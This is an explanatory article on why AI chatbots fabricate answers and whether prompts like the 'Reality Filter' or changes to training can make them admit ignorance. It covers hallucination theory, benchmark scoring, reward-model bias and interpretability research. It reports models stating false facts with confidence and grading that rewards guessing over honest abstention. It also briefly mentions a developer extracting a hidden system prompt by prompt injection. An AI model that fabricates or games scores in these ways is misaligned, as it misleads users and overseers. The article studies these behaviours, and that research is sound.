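# Getting AI chatbots to admit ignorance and label speculation: why instructions are needed and whether training can replace them

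## What users ask chatbots to do, and the terms needed

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. This process produces both true and false statements, and the false ones are often worded just as specifically and confidently. Many people therefore give their chatbot standing instructions to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know, to make nothing up, and to label guesses as guesses.

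Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a small example of such a rule failing in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author and a researcher at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They told it to reply with a day and month, and only if it knew. In three attempts in May 2025, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Even someone who didn't know that could tell that at least two were wrong, because the dates differed.

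When asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, three models each gave a different wrong title, and they dated the work 2002, 2005 and 2007 instead of 2001. DeepSeek-V3 also failed on a question that required no obscure knowledge. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, again only if it knew, it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, although the word has one D. These are anecdotes about models from the spring of 2025, and the birthday request had a weakness, because it specified a format for the answer but not what to say if the model didn't know.

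### The Reality Filter

In July 2023 OpenAI added "custom instructions", a setting that lets ChatGPT users write their rules once instead of retyping them. The user's text becomes part of the system prompt, the standing text that a developer places before a conversation. Willison's *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented* gives the wording that OpenAI put around the user's text, which another developer had got the model to reveal. In it, OpenAI told the model that the user's profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests and that it should judge the profile's relevance before answering. The wording is old now, but it shows that a custom instruction is more text for the model to read. The setting doesn't check replies against the user's rules.

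One widely copied text for this box is the "Reality Filter", a list of ten rules. It appears nearly word for word in newsletters, social media posts and a French page, *À ajouter dans les custom instructions* ("to add to the custom instructions"). The first rule forbids presenting "generated, inferred, speculated, or deduced content as fact". Other rules give the model stock sentences such as "I cannot verify this" and require it to label speculation at the start of a sentence with "[Inference]", "[Speculation]" or "[Unverified]". Claims that use words like "Guarantee" and "Eliminates" also need a label unless they have a source. If the model breaks a rule, it must print a correction.

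It is unclear who wrote the prompt. One repost credits a Reddit thread without naming an author. Prompts under this name were already circulating by June 2025, when Bhargava posted *The Dangerous Fiction of the AI Reality Filter*, which can be dated by its reference to a New York Times article of the same weekend. Bhargava complained that the trick works only "sometimes", which is not good enough when chatbots can draw vulnerable people into delusions.

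Some promoters claim far more. Mythos says its *Anti-Hallucination Protocol*, a stricter variant with mandatory labels and forbidden phrases, reduces false factual claims by 94% and eliminates fake citations. The page doesn't give the number of questions tested or a comparison with the same model without the prompt, so the figures are not evidence that the prompt works.

A more useful source is the newsletter AI Signal, whose writer spent three weeks on a shorter version and supplied a test for it. The user pastes in the rules, then asks for the findings of an invented 2023 report on "Project Chimera" from DARPA, the US military's research agency. If the chatbot describes the findings anyway, the rules "didn't stick", and the writer suggests pasting them again or starting a new chat. This advice implies that the prompt sometimes fails, and it comes from someone with good reason to like the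 prompt. In Tom's Guide's *I test AI tools for a living*, a journalist was still using reusable prompts of this kind in 2026 and found them helpful, though the results "weren't perfect".

### Five behaviours in one prompt

The Reality Filter requires several behaviours that depend on different abilities, although it reads like a single request for honesty. The chatbot must abstain when it doesn't know, label inference and speculation, invent no sources, ask for missing information, and avoid words of certainty. The filter also includes a few rules on other matters, such as not paraphrasing the user's words.

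Abstaining requires a model to judge once per question whether it has the answer, while labelling requires it to judge where every sentence came from. A model that abstains well can therefore still label badly. For example, it could decline to give Kalai's birthday but then, when asked for a short biography, mix recalled facts with guesses without marking which are which.

The meaning of the labels is also unclear. An inference isn't necessarily doubtful. If a report gives a company's revenue and costs, the profit is an inference, but it is as reliable as the report. A model without a search tool cannot verify anything it recalls, so "[Unverified]", taken literally, would apply even to its statement that Paris is the capital of France. The label is useful to the user only if it reflects the model's confidence.

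The Reality Filter is weak on invented sources. Its general ban on presenting generated content as fact covers them, but no rule specifically mentions citations. The filter also exempts strong claims from labelling if they have a source, and a made-up reference appears to satisfy that condition. Other prompts of this type explicitly forbid invented titles, authors and links. Users want that rule because, as the dissertation example shows, a title, a university and a year look like evidence that somebody looked the source up.

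Asking for missing information means requesting something the user has and the model lacks. In *My “prove it first” Custom Instructions for coding*, a programmer on OpenAI's user forum described how the assistant kept suggesting changes that sounded right but had no basis in the project's files. Applying them broke other parts of the program. The model should have asked to see the relevant file, because general knowledge of programming could not tell it what the file contained.

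Avoiding words of certainty is the most superficial of the five, since a model can comply by changing only its wording. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday can still write "His birthday is probably 15 June" without using a forbidden word. A good result on one of these behaviours is therefore weak evidence about the other four, and anyone who claims that a prompt "works" has to specify which of them it improved.

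### What the developers advise

The companies that build the models have given similar advice for years. In *Minimizing hallucinations*, a 2024 documentation page, Anthropic recommended explicitly allowing its model, Claude, to say "I don't know", which it called giving Claude "an out". The sample system prompt tells the model to say so whenever it is unsure or lacks information. Anthropic's example question is about the capital of Burkina Faso, which Claude could be expected to know, so the example shows how to word the instruction but not what effect it has.

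The current version, Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, still had this advice at the top in November 2026. Anthropic writes that the technique "can drastically reduce false information", but gives no measurement. The page also describes a checking procedure for work with documents. After drafting a press release, for example, the model looks for a direct quotation to support each claim and replaces any unsupported claim with empty brackets. This is a much firmer test than the model's own confidence, but it requires documents to check against.

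*Three Hidden Instructions That Stop Claude from Hallucinating*, by weihaoqu, records a question from users who came across Anthropic's page: "Why aren't these the defaults?" Much of the answer is that developers train and grade models in ways that can reward guessing.

For ambiguous questions, OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* gives developers a block of text to paste into a system prompt. Its rules closely match those of the Reality Filter. The model must either ask up to three clarifying questions or give two or three interpretations with labelled assumptions. It must never fabricate exact figures, line numbers or references when uncertain. For legal, financial and safety matters, OpenAI adds a final check in which the model rereads its answer for unstated assumptions and for words like "always" and "guaranteed", and softens what it finds.

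Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that a blanket "do not infer" or "do not guess" can make the model fail at basic logic and arithmetic, because it applies the ban to everything. In the guide's example, a user asks for a company's profit and adds "Do not infer", although the answer requires an inference. The guide suggests permitting calculation and deduction from the supplied text while excluding outside information. For obscure topics, and for tasks the model may be unable to do, such as opening a live web page, it recommends telling the model to verify first that it has the information or the ability, and to print "No Info" and stop if it cannot verify this.

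OpenAI's later guides move away from lists of prohibitions. The *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* tells developers to reserve "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for rules that have no exceptions, and to define what the model should do when evidence is missing. It adds that missing evidence should not automatically become a factual "no". Another of the guides, *Using GPT-5.6*, advises developers to state each instruction once, which is relevant to whether long lists work at all.

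OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would have made assumptions. For developers who don't want this, it supplies prompts that tell the model to act on reasonable inferences and leave out unrequested disclaimers. A rule written to make an older model more cautious may therefore be redundant with a newer one, or may make it stop too often.

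### Terms

Unlike a prompt, which changes only a model's input, training changes the model itself. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any document but is not yet an assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant. This stage includes fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples of good responses, and reinforcement learning, in which the model's responses are scored and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

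People usually call a confident false statement from a model a "hallucination". Kalai and colleagues use the word for plausible falsehoods, and note that other researchers use it for any output without a basis in the training data or the prompt. Fabrication is a narrower term for a specific answer, presented as fact, for which the model has no adequate knowledge or evidence. This definition includes guesses that happen to be correct, but excludes errors the model learned from a mistaken textbook.

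Abstention means declining to answer, whether by saying "I don't know" or by asking for missing information. Over-abstention means declining questions the model would have answered correctly. Coverage is the share of questions a model answers.

### One hundred questions

The counts below show how two small OpenAI models of 2025 would respond to 100 short factual questions, each with one right answer. Every response is right, wrong or an abstention. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, reports the percentages behind these counts, which come from SimpleQA, a test made of questions of this kind. Coverage and the last row are calculated from the counts.

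| Out of 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Abstained | 52 | 1 |
| Coverage | 48% | 99% |
| Right, among questions answered | 46% | 24% |

Most public rankings use accuracy, which is the first row alone. By that measure o4-mini wins, 24 to 22. It attempted 51 more questions than the other model, and got two more right and 49 more wrong. The two models differ in more than their readiness to guess, so this is a rough comparison. But an accuracy score leaves out the difference in errors, because it gives zero for both a wrong answer and an "I don't know." OpenAI regards errors as worse than abstentions, and its Model Spec, the published document on how its models should behave, ranks expressing uncertainty above giving confident information that may be wrong.

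Counting wrong answers alone would be no better, because a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors but have zero coverage. Over-abstention is harder to see in such a table. gpt-5-thinking-mini might have answered some of the 52 questions it declined correctly, but a tester would have to make it answer them to find out. The table also doesn't separate fabrications from other responses, since the wrong answers can include honest errors and the right ones can include lucky guesses.

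To choose well between answering and abstaining, a model needs an estimate of how likely it is to be right. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a calibrated model makes 100 claims with 70% confidence in each, about 70 of them are true. Calibration does not require wide knowledge. In OpenAI's example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can answer a question in Māori with "I don't know", while a model with some knowledge of the language has to determine its confidence.

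Calibration does not guarantee honest answers either. Suppose a model gives each of the 365 dates an equal chance, about 0.3%, of being a stranger's birthday. The model is well calibrated, but if it answers "15 June" without qualification, it has still fabricated an answer.

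## How training leaves models guessing

A model that has never read a particular person's birthday can still state one. Its pretraining corpus contains many sentences that state birthdays, and the model learns to produce such sentences about as often as they appear there. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) formalizes this as a theorem. It also argues that the usual ways of grading models reward them for continuing to guess after pretraining. The article is a revised version of the 2025 paper that used Kalai's own birthday as an example.

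### From judging statements to writing them

The proof starts with judging whether a finished statement is valid, which is easier than writing one. Suppose a tester mixes true statements from the corpus with an equal number of random false ones and wants to classify each. A language model can be used for this without extra training. It assigns a probability to every possible text, so the tester can count a statement as valid when its probability is above some cut-off. Kalai and colleagues show that a model that classifies statements badly this way must also write falsehoods, at roughly twice the rate at which it misclassifies them.

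This needed a proof because some models never write a falsehood, such as one that always replies "I don't know" or one that only repeats sentences from an error-free corpus. Both fail at the task of pretraining, however, which is to give every text about the probability it has in the language at large. The bound therefore includes a term for how far a model departs from those probabilities:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

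- err is the probability that the model writes an error.
- V is the set of valid texts, E is the set of plausible errors, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in them.
- err_iiv ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") is the share of statements the model misjudges, when half come from the training distribution, half are random draws from E, and the cut-off is a probability of 1/|E|.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. Take all the texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives this group and the group's true share of the training distribution.

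The factor of two comes from the false statements that the model wrongly accepts. False statements make up half of the judging test and all count equally, so each of the |E| false statements has a weight of 1/(2|E|). But the model accepts a statement only if its probability of writing that statement is above 1/|E|, which is more than twice that weight.

The other mistakes are true statements that the model wrongly rejects because it gives them too little probability. If such statements make up much of the corpus, a calibrated model must give a large total probability to texts below the cut-off. There are |V| true statements, and each one below the cut-off gets at most 1/|E|, so together they get at most |V|/|E| and the rest goes to errors. The ratio |V|/|E| is usually small because there are far more errors than true statements. A birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates for each right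 one.

δ is small after pretraining because of what pretraining minimises. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to real text. If the model gave the group above the cut-off too much or too little probability in total, scaling the whole group down or up would lower the loss, so training would not yet have reached a minimum. In a chart from OpenAI that Kalai and colleagues reprint in their 2025 preprint, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, and less so after reinforcement learning.

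This kind of calibration concerns the text a model writes, not its confidence in an answer. A model could correctly estimate that "15 June" has a 0.3% chance of being right and therefore abstain. It would then write "I don't know" far more often than the corpus does, which would make δ large, and the bound would no longer guarantee errors. So the theorem applies to base models, and post-training could still do better.

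It also indicates which errors to expect, since err_iiv is large only where valid and invalid statements are hard to tell apart. Models rarely misspell because spelling follows regular patterns. Counting letters follows a rule too, but models read text in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, which makes individual letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled out DEEPSEEK letter by letter and correctly counted one D, whereas DeepSeek-V3 had counted too many. Birthdays follow no pattern a model could learn, so a better model trained on the same data would not help.

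### Facts that appear once

The corpus alone is enough to estimate the error rate for facts without a pattern. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday it gives only once. If you remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining 999 don't include that person's birthday. By the same reasoning, there is about a 20% chance that the next birthday statement from the same source will be about someone whose birthday isn't in the corpus. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once to estimate the share not yet seen.

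The predicted errors therefore fall on people who are missing from the data. The model may have memorised the 200 birthdays that appear once, which are used only to estimate how much is missing. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, relies on the fact that training cannot favour the right date for a missing person, as if that date were drawn at random after training. A calibrated model still gives dates as often as the corpus does, and 364 out of 365 of these guesses are wrong. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should fabricate on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

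The full bound subtracts some corrections. With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr (the "singleton rate") is the share of training examples whose question has an answer exactly once in the data, |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays the second term is about half a percentage point. With 100 million examples the third is about 1.5 points, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of about 18% in a perfectly calibrated model. With 1,000 examples the third term is greater than 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing, so the small corpus above illustrates only the reasoning. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to about the singleton rate, which means that the bound is close to the best possible.

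The theorem makes strong assumptions: the corpus contains no errors, each answer is random and independent of the others, each fact can be written in only one way, and questions come up as often in use as in the corpus. Errors in the data and several ways of writing a fact would probably lead to more errors. Users who mostly ask about famous people would see fewer errors than the theorem predicts. The bound holds however many honest "I don't know"s the corpus contains, because those sentences reflect what their human writers didn't know, which is a poor guide to the facts a model lacks.

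This account explains invented references less well. Authors publicise their work, so most titles appear many times, on personal pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists. The singleton rate should be low, yet references have been a prominent source of hallucinations. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Rarity in the data is therefore only part of the reason users need a rule against made-up citations.

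### A test on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. PNAS published their work in February 2026. The reviewers were Kalai and Santosh Vempala, who devised the theory.

They began with bigram models, which predict each item only from the one before it. The facts were IMDb film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Each model learned from 10,000 records and then generated 10,000 more. As the share of facts that appeared only once (the singleton rate) rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. That is about half the singleton rate, but the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

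Next they fine-tuned four older language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on invented biographies. Again, the models produced fewer false details when fewer facts appeared only once in the data. They then deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating 5% of the examples ten times each in the last third of training. The smaller T5 model's hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%, while its accuracy stayed about the same. Without the repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly but hallucination stayed high. Their explanation is that repetition makes the model overconfident about some true facts, so it states those more often and makes fewer risky guesses.

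This supports the prediction that a model can make fewer errors by departing from calibration. But the 40% figure is a poor guide to chatbots. In the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8–10%. Miao and Kearns also used template biographies in fine-tuning, so they did not measure the effect in a real pretraining corpus.

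### Whether fabrication is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the broader claim that every language model a computer can run will hallucinate, however its developers trained it. The proof uses Georg Cantor's method of diagonalization. The researchers list all the models, counting each stage of training as a separate model, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂. They then define the "truth" so that the right answer to s₀ differs from h₀'s answer, the right answer to s₁ differs from h₁'s, and so on down the list. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question. A variant of the proof makes every model wrong about infinitely many.

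*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) restates this argument and adds one about the halting problem. No program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. A model that always answers yes or no to such questions must therefore be wrong on infinitely many of them.

These proofs show that no model can be right about everything, but being wrong is different from fabricating. Xu and colleagues define hallucination as any output other than the single correct one, so an "I don't know" would count. Later in the paper they concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may decline any number of questions before it answers one. They maintain that once it answers any question outside its training data, it will hallucinate in some formal world, but they construct the truth of that world to defeat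 the model. The theorem doesn't show how often people ask such questions. It also doesn't apply to a model that can look things up, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues reply that a program without hallucinations is easy to build. It would have a calculator and a database of questions with answers, and would say "I don't know" to everything else. This refutes the claim that fabrication is inevitable, although nobody would want to use such a program as a chatbot. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts that some errors are unavoidable but argues that they need not be frequent. The impossibility proofs don't settle the practical issue for users, which is how many questions a model must leave unanswered to keep its fabrications rare.

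### Why guessing wins under ordinary grading

Post-training could teach a model to abstain on questions where pretraining taught it to guess, but whether developers keep a method that does this depends partly on how they score the model. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so an answer with probability q of being right earns q points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Even guessing a birthday at random, with 1 chance in 365 of being right, earns about 0.003 points on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring, because whatever the test-taker believes, at least one answer has some chance of being marked right.

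A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points, the average value of answering is

q − (1 − q)L

This is above zero when q is greater than t = L/(1 + L). At L = 3, the threshold t is 75%. A model with a 60% chance of being right should then abstain, because answering scores an average of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points. A model with an 80% chance should answer, because it scores an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and the scoring is ordinary accuracy.

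A grader can give partial credit of t for abstaining instead of subtracting points for errors. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and an error earns 0, a model again does best by answering only when it is more than 75% confident. Some school exams use this principle. The American SAT used to deduct points for wrong answers, and its instructions included this rule.

The same scoring can encourage guessing during reinforcement learning. Developers often train models on problems with checkable answers and use correctness as the reward. As *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) points out, abstaining then earns no more than a wrong answer. Adding a penalty for wrong answers doesn't guarantee that a model will abstain. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a small model trained with a threshold of 75% still answered 94% of its maths problems, because training had raised its accuracy above the threshold.

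### Ten benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues checked how common this kind of grading is among ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards, mostly as they stood in June 2025. Nine of the ten give no credit for "I don't know".

| Benchmark | How it scores a response | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| BBH | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
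| MATH (hardest level), Omni-MATH | Match with a reference answer | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Multiple choice or match with a reference answer | None |
| IFEval | A program checks whether the response followed instructions | None |
| SWE-bench | The software fix passes its tests | None |
| WildBench | A language model rates the response from 1 to 10 | Partial |

WildBench, the exception, may be no better than the other benchmarks. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a response that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could thus score lower than a fabrication. Language models used as graders also sometimes accept a long wrong answer as correct, which further encourages guessing.

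The survey covers only ten tests, and they vary in how relevant they are to fabrication. SWE-bench measures whether code works and IFEval whether text follows formatting rules, so neither rewards made-up facts. Humanity's Last Exam publishes a separate calibration score, but it doesn't count toward the main ranking. Still, the survey supports the narrower point that a developer who trained a model to abstain more would gain nothing on nine of the ten tests, and would lose points whenever a guess would have been right.

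### What accuracy hides on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues also reran SimpleQA on two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the remaining 63.2%. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined to answer 2.6%. These figures differ somewhat from those in OpenAI's 2025 summary, but the pattern is the same.

If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses L points, GPT-5-mini scores 16.0 − 20.8L per 100 questions and o4-mini scores 20.6 − 76.8L. These scores are equal when L is about 0.08, so a penalty of about a twelfth of a point is enough to cancel o4-mini's 4.6-point lead in accuracy. At a penalty of one point, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 and o4-mini −56.2, both lower than the zero they would get by declining every question.

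In a further run, the researchers told GPT-5-mini that there was no penalty and that it should make its best guess. It declined only 1.5% of the questions, and got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. It answered about 62 more questions in every hundred than before but got only about 6 more right, so fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were correct, compared with more than four in ten of its earlier answers. Its earlier abstentions were therefore mostly well placed. Its lower accuracy in the earlier run came from caution, since o4-mini got only 20.2% right when also told to guess.

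Kalai and colleagues tried a simple check on four larger models to show how scoring by accuracy can count against a useful method. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether the two answers agree. If they don't, it replies "I don't know". The table gives scores per 100 questions when the prompt contains nothing about scoring.

| Model | Accuracy, without and with the check | Score if an error costs 1 point, without and with the check |
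|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy and raised every model's penalised score. A developer who looked only at accuracy would discard it.

### Raters and reward models

Besides benchmarks, post-training uses scores based on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they would choose. The chatbot is then trained to get high scores from the reward model. If raters prefer answers without hedges, or the reward model scores those answers higher, the chatbot learns to leave out hedges whether or not it is sure.

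Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for this dislike in both places. They had an open reward model score replies to questions about capital cities, using 30 wordings. Plain statements such as "It's Nouakchott" averaged 4.03, replies with expressions of certainty such as "I'm 100% certain" averaged 0.82, and hedged replies averaged −1.86.

They then searched four sets of human comparisons used to train this reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the responses that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected responses, at 2.95% against 2.72%. So the raters favoured plain statements over both hedges and expressions of certainty. But the differences are small, and the comparisons don't hold the content constant. People may hedge more when their answers are worse, so raters could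 have been rejecting the answers rather than the hedges.

Differences between models at different stages of training fit the same explanation. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the fine-tuned model used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the version trained on human feedback used more expressions of certainty than hedges. These models predate 2024, and the versions may also differ in other ways.

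The preference for plain statements matters because readers take them as confident, so a model that stops hedging sounds sure of everything, even if it never says it is. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of a chatbot's answers to hard questions about capitals, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that expressed certainty. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

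Experiments that hold the answer fixed give firmer evidence of bias in reward models. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to identical responses. Reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the versions with higher confidence scores, even when the original raters had rejected the response.

Newer reward models still have this bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the one that Zhou and colleagues had used and the one at the top of a leading ranking. The study took questions from four datasets on reasoning and knowledge, and added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. A good reward model should score a hedged wrong answer above a direct wrong answer, because the hedge warns the reader. All five scored the direct one higher. When only the correct answer had the hedge,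 their accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average.

Fein and colleagues partly removed the bias without retraining. They compared a reward model's internal activity on hedged answers with its activity on the same answers stated directly, and took the average difference as a "direction" for hedging. They then subtracted the component along this direction from the activity before the model computed its score. Afterwards, the reward models tended to prefer direct answers on questions they could judge correctly and hedged answers on questions they got wrong. Their average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

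A similar correction for stated confidence ("low", "medium" or "high") gave mixed results. It raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one reward model, but at the same strength lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Fein and colleagues did not train a chatbot against the corrected reward models, so the correction's effect on a chatbot's answers is unknown.

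### How much the benchmarks explain

Accuracy scores reward guessing as a matter of arithmetic. The claim that they are the main reason fabrication persists is about what developers do, and the evidence for it is much weaker. The consistency-check experiment shows what a developer who cared only about accuracy would decide, but not that any developer has made that decision. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which can choose its own training rewards regardless of what public leaderboards measure. Even Kalai and colleagues write in OpenAI's summary that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

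Benchmarks may put pressure on developers to build models that guess, but a developer can resist it. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most SimpleQA questions, while accuracy still dominated the leaderboards and even though the model scored lower than its predecessor.

Bias in raters and reward models is a separate cause that new benchmark rules would not remove. A laboratory could penalize errors on every public test and still train its chatbot with a reward model that scores a direct wrong answer above a hedged one. Nobody has yet measured how much each cause contributes, which would require training copies of the same model that differ only in the benchmarks that guided their development or only in the reward model.

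Stating a penalty in the prompt often fails to produce the right amount of abstention, which is another difficulty for the incentive account. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four large models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment scored below zero. *Honesty over Accuracy* found that 11 leading models almost never abstained, even when the penalty for an error was 100 points. If models guessed only because they expected no penalty, telling them about one should have been enough.

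Defenders of the incentive account can reply that one sentence in a prompt won't undo a habit learned over a long period of training. On that view, models could abstain at the right times if their training had rewarded it. Alternatively, models may misjudge their own chance of being right, which would lead them to choose badly under any scoring rule. Which explanation is closer to the truth depends on what information a model has about its own knowledge when it answers.

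## What happens inside a model that does not know

Language models carry some information about whether they know an answer, but it is imperfect and often has too little influence on what they write. Early evidence came from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022), which tested models with up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). A model answered a question, then was shown its answer and asked whether it was true or false. Answers to which the largest model gave more than a 50% probability of being true were far more likely to be right than its answers overall. These ratings were poorly calibrated unless the prompt included worked examples. They improved when the model also saw five of its own attempts at the question, a method similar to the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues later tried.

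The researchers then trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. For each trivia question they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were right as the training target. They scored these predictions by AUROC, the chance that a random question the model can answer gets a higher score than a random one it can't. Guesswork gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The largest model reached 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 when the task was guessing the last word of a story passage. Training on that task as well raised the second figure to 0.85.

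A high score seems to depend partly on information about the model itself, not only on which questions are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different training data, and each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

Even then, models did not always use their ability to judge answers. The largest model was well calibrated when it judged single answers as true or false. But when the researchers replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", the model chose that option too rarely and its accuracy fell sharply.

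### How a familiar name can lead to a fabrication

Anthropic later looked for the mechanism behind abstention in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built an approximate copy of the model that replaces its hard-to-read neurons with 30 million "features", many of which each respond to a single recognisable concept. They used the copy to trace which features led to a response, then strengthened or weakened those features in the real model to see whether the response changed.

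One of their examples is Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Claude continued with "Pickleball", as a text predictor would. When the same thing was put to it as a user's question, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features produced the apology. Features that respond to any chat between a user and an assistant activate this group, so declining appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names increase the group's activation further.

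Michael Jordan's name activates "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, so Claude answers "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the known-entity features for Batkin, Claude named seemingly random sports, including chess.

This circuit can misfire because Claude can recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about the person. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. When they asked for one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, Claude said it couldn't confidently name one. The known-entity features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined that question too.

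The Karpathy example suggests a cause of invented references that the singleton rate doesn't measure. A familiar author's name may be enough to switch off the default refusal, even if the model can't recall what that author wrote. But this is a single example, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also had to push features much harder than normal to change the responses. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan, so the circuit they describe is only part of the mechanism.

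Work on other models supports the general idea. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found directions in a base model's internal activity that indicate whether it recognises an athlete or a film. Adding these directions to the chat version's activity, a technique called steering, changed how often it refused. This suggests that the familiarity signal comes from pretraining and that fine-tuning connects it to refusal. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), adding a published "unknown entity" direction raised abstentions from 132 to 316 out of 400.

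The familiarity signal can also make a model refuse too often. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), the open model Gemma 4 12B refused questions about seven of 42 well-known athletes, mostly those whose names produced a weaker signal. Steering well-known names towards "unfamiliar" steadily raised refusals. Steering in random directions at the same strength never produced a refusal in Polish and only made the text incoherent, so the effect was specific to familiarity.

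Even a reliable familiarity signal would miss some fabrications. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates fabrications with no basis in what the model learned from those that follow a strong but misleading association. Inside the model, the second kind looks much like correct recall, and standard detectors miss it. Claude's answer about Karpathy may be of this kind, since he and the paper in that answer are both closely associated with deep learning.

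### Early commitment and late correction

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined why models answer unanswerable questions even when their internal activity contains signs that the questions can't be answered. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three types of unanswerable question: open questions with no definitive answer, questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and multi-step questions missing a necessary document. Each test also included answerable questions.

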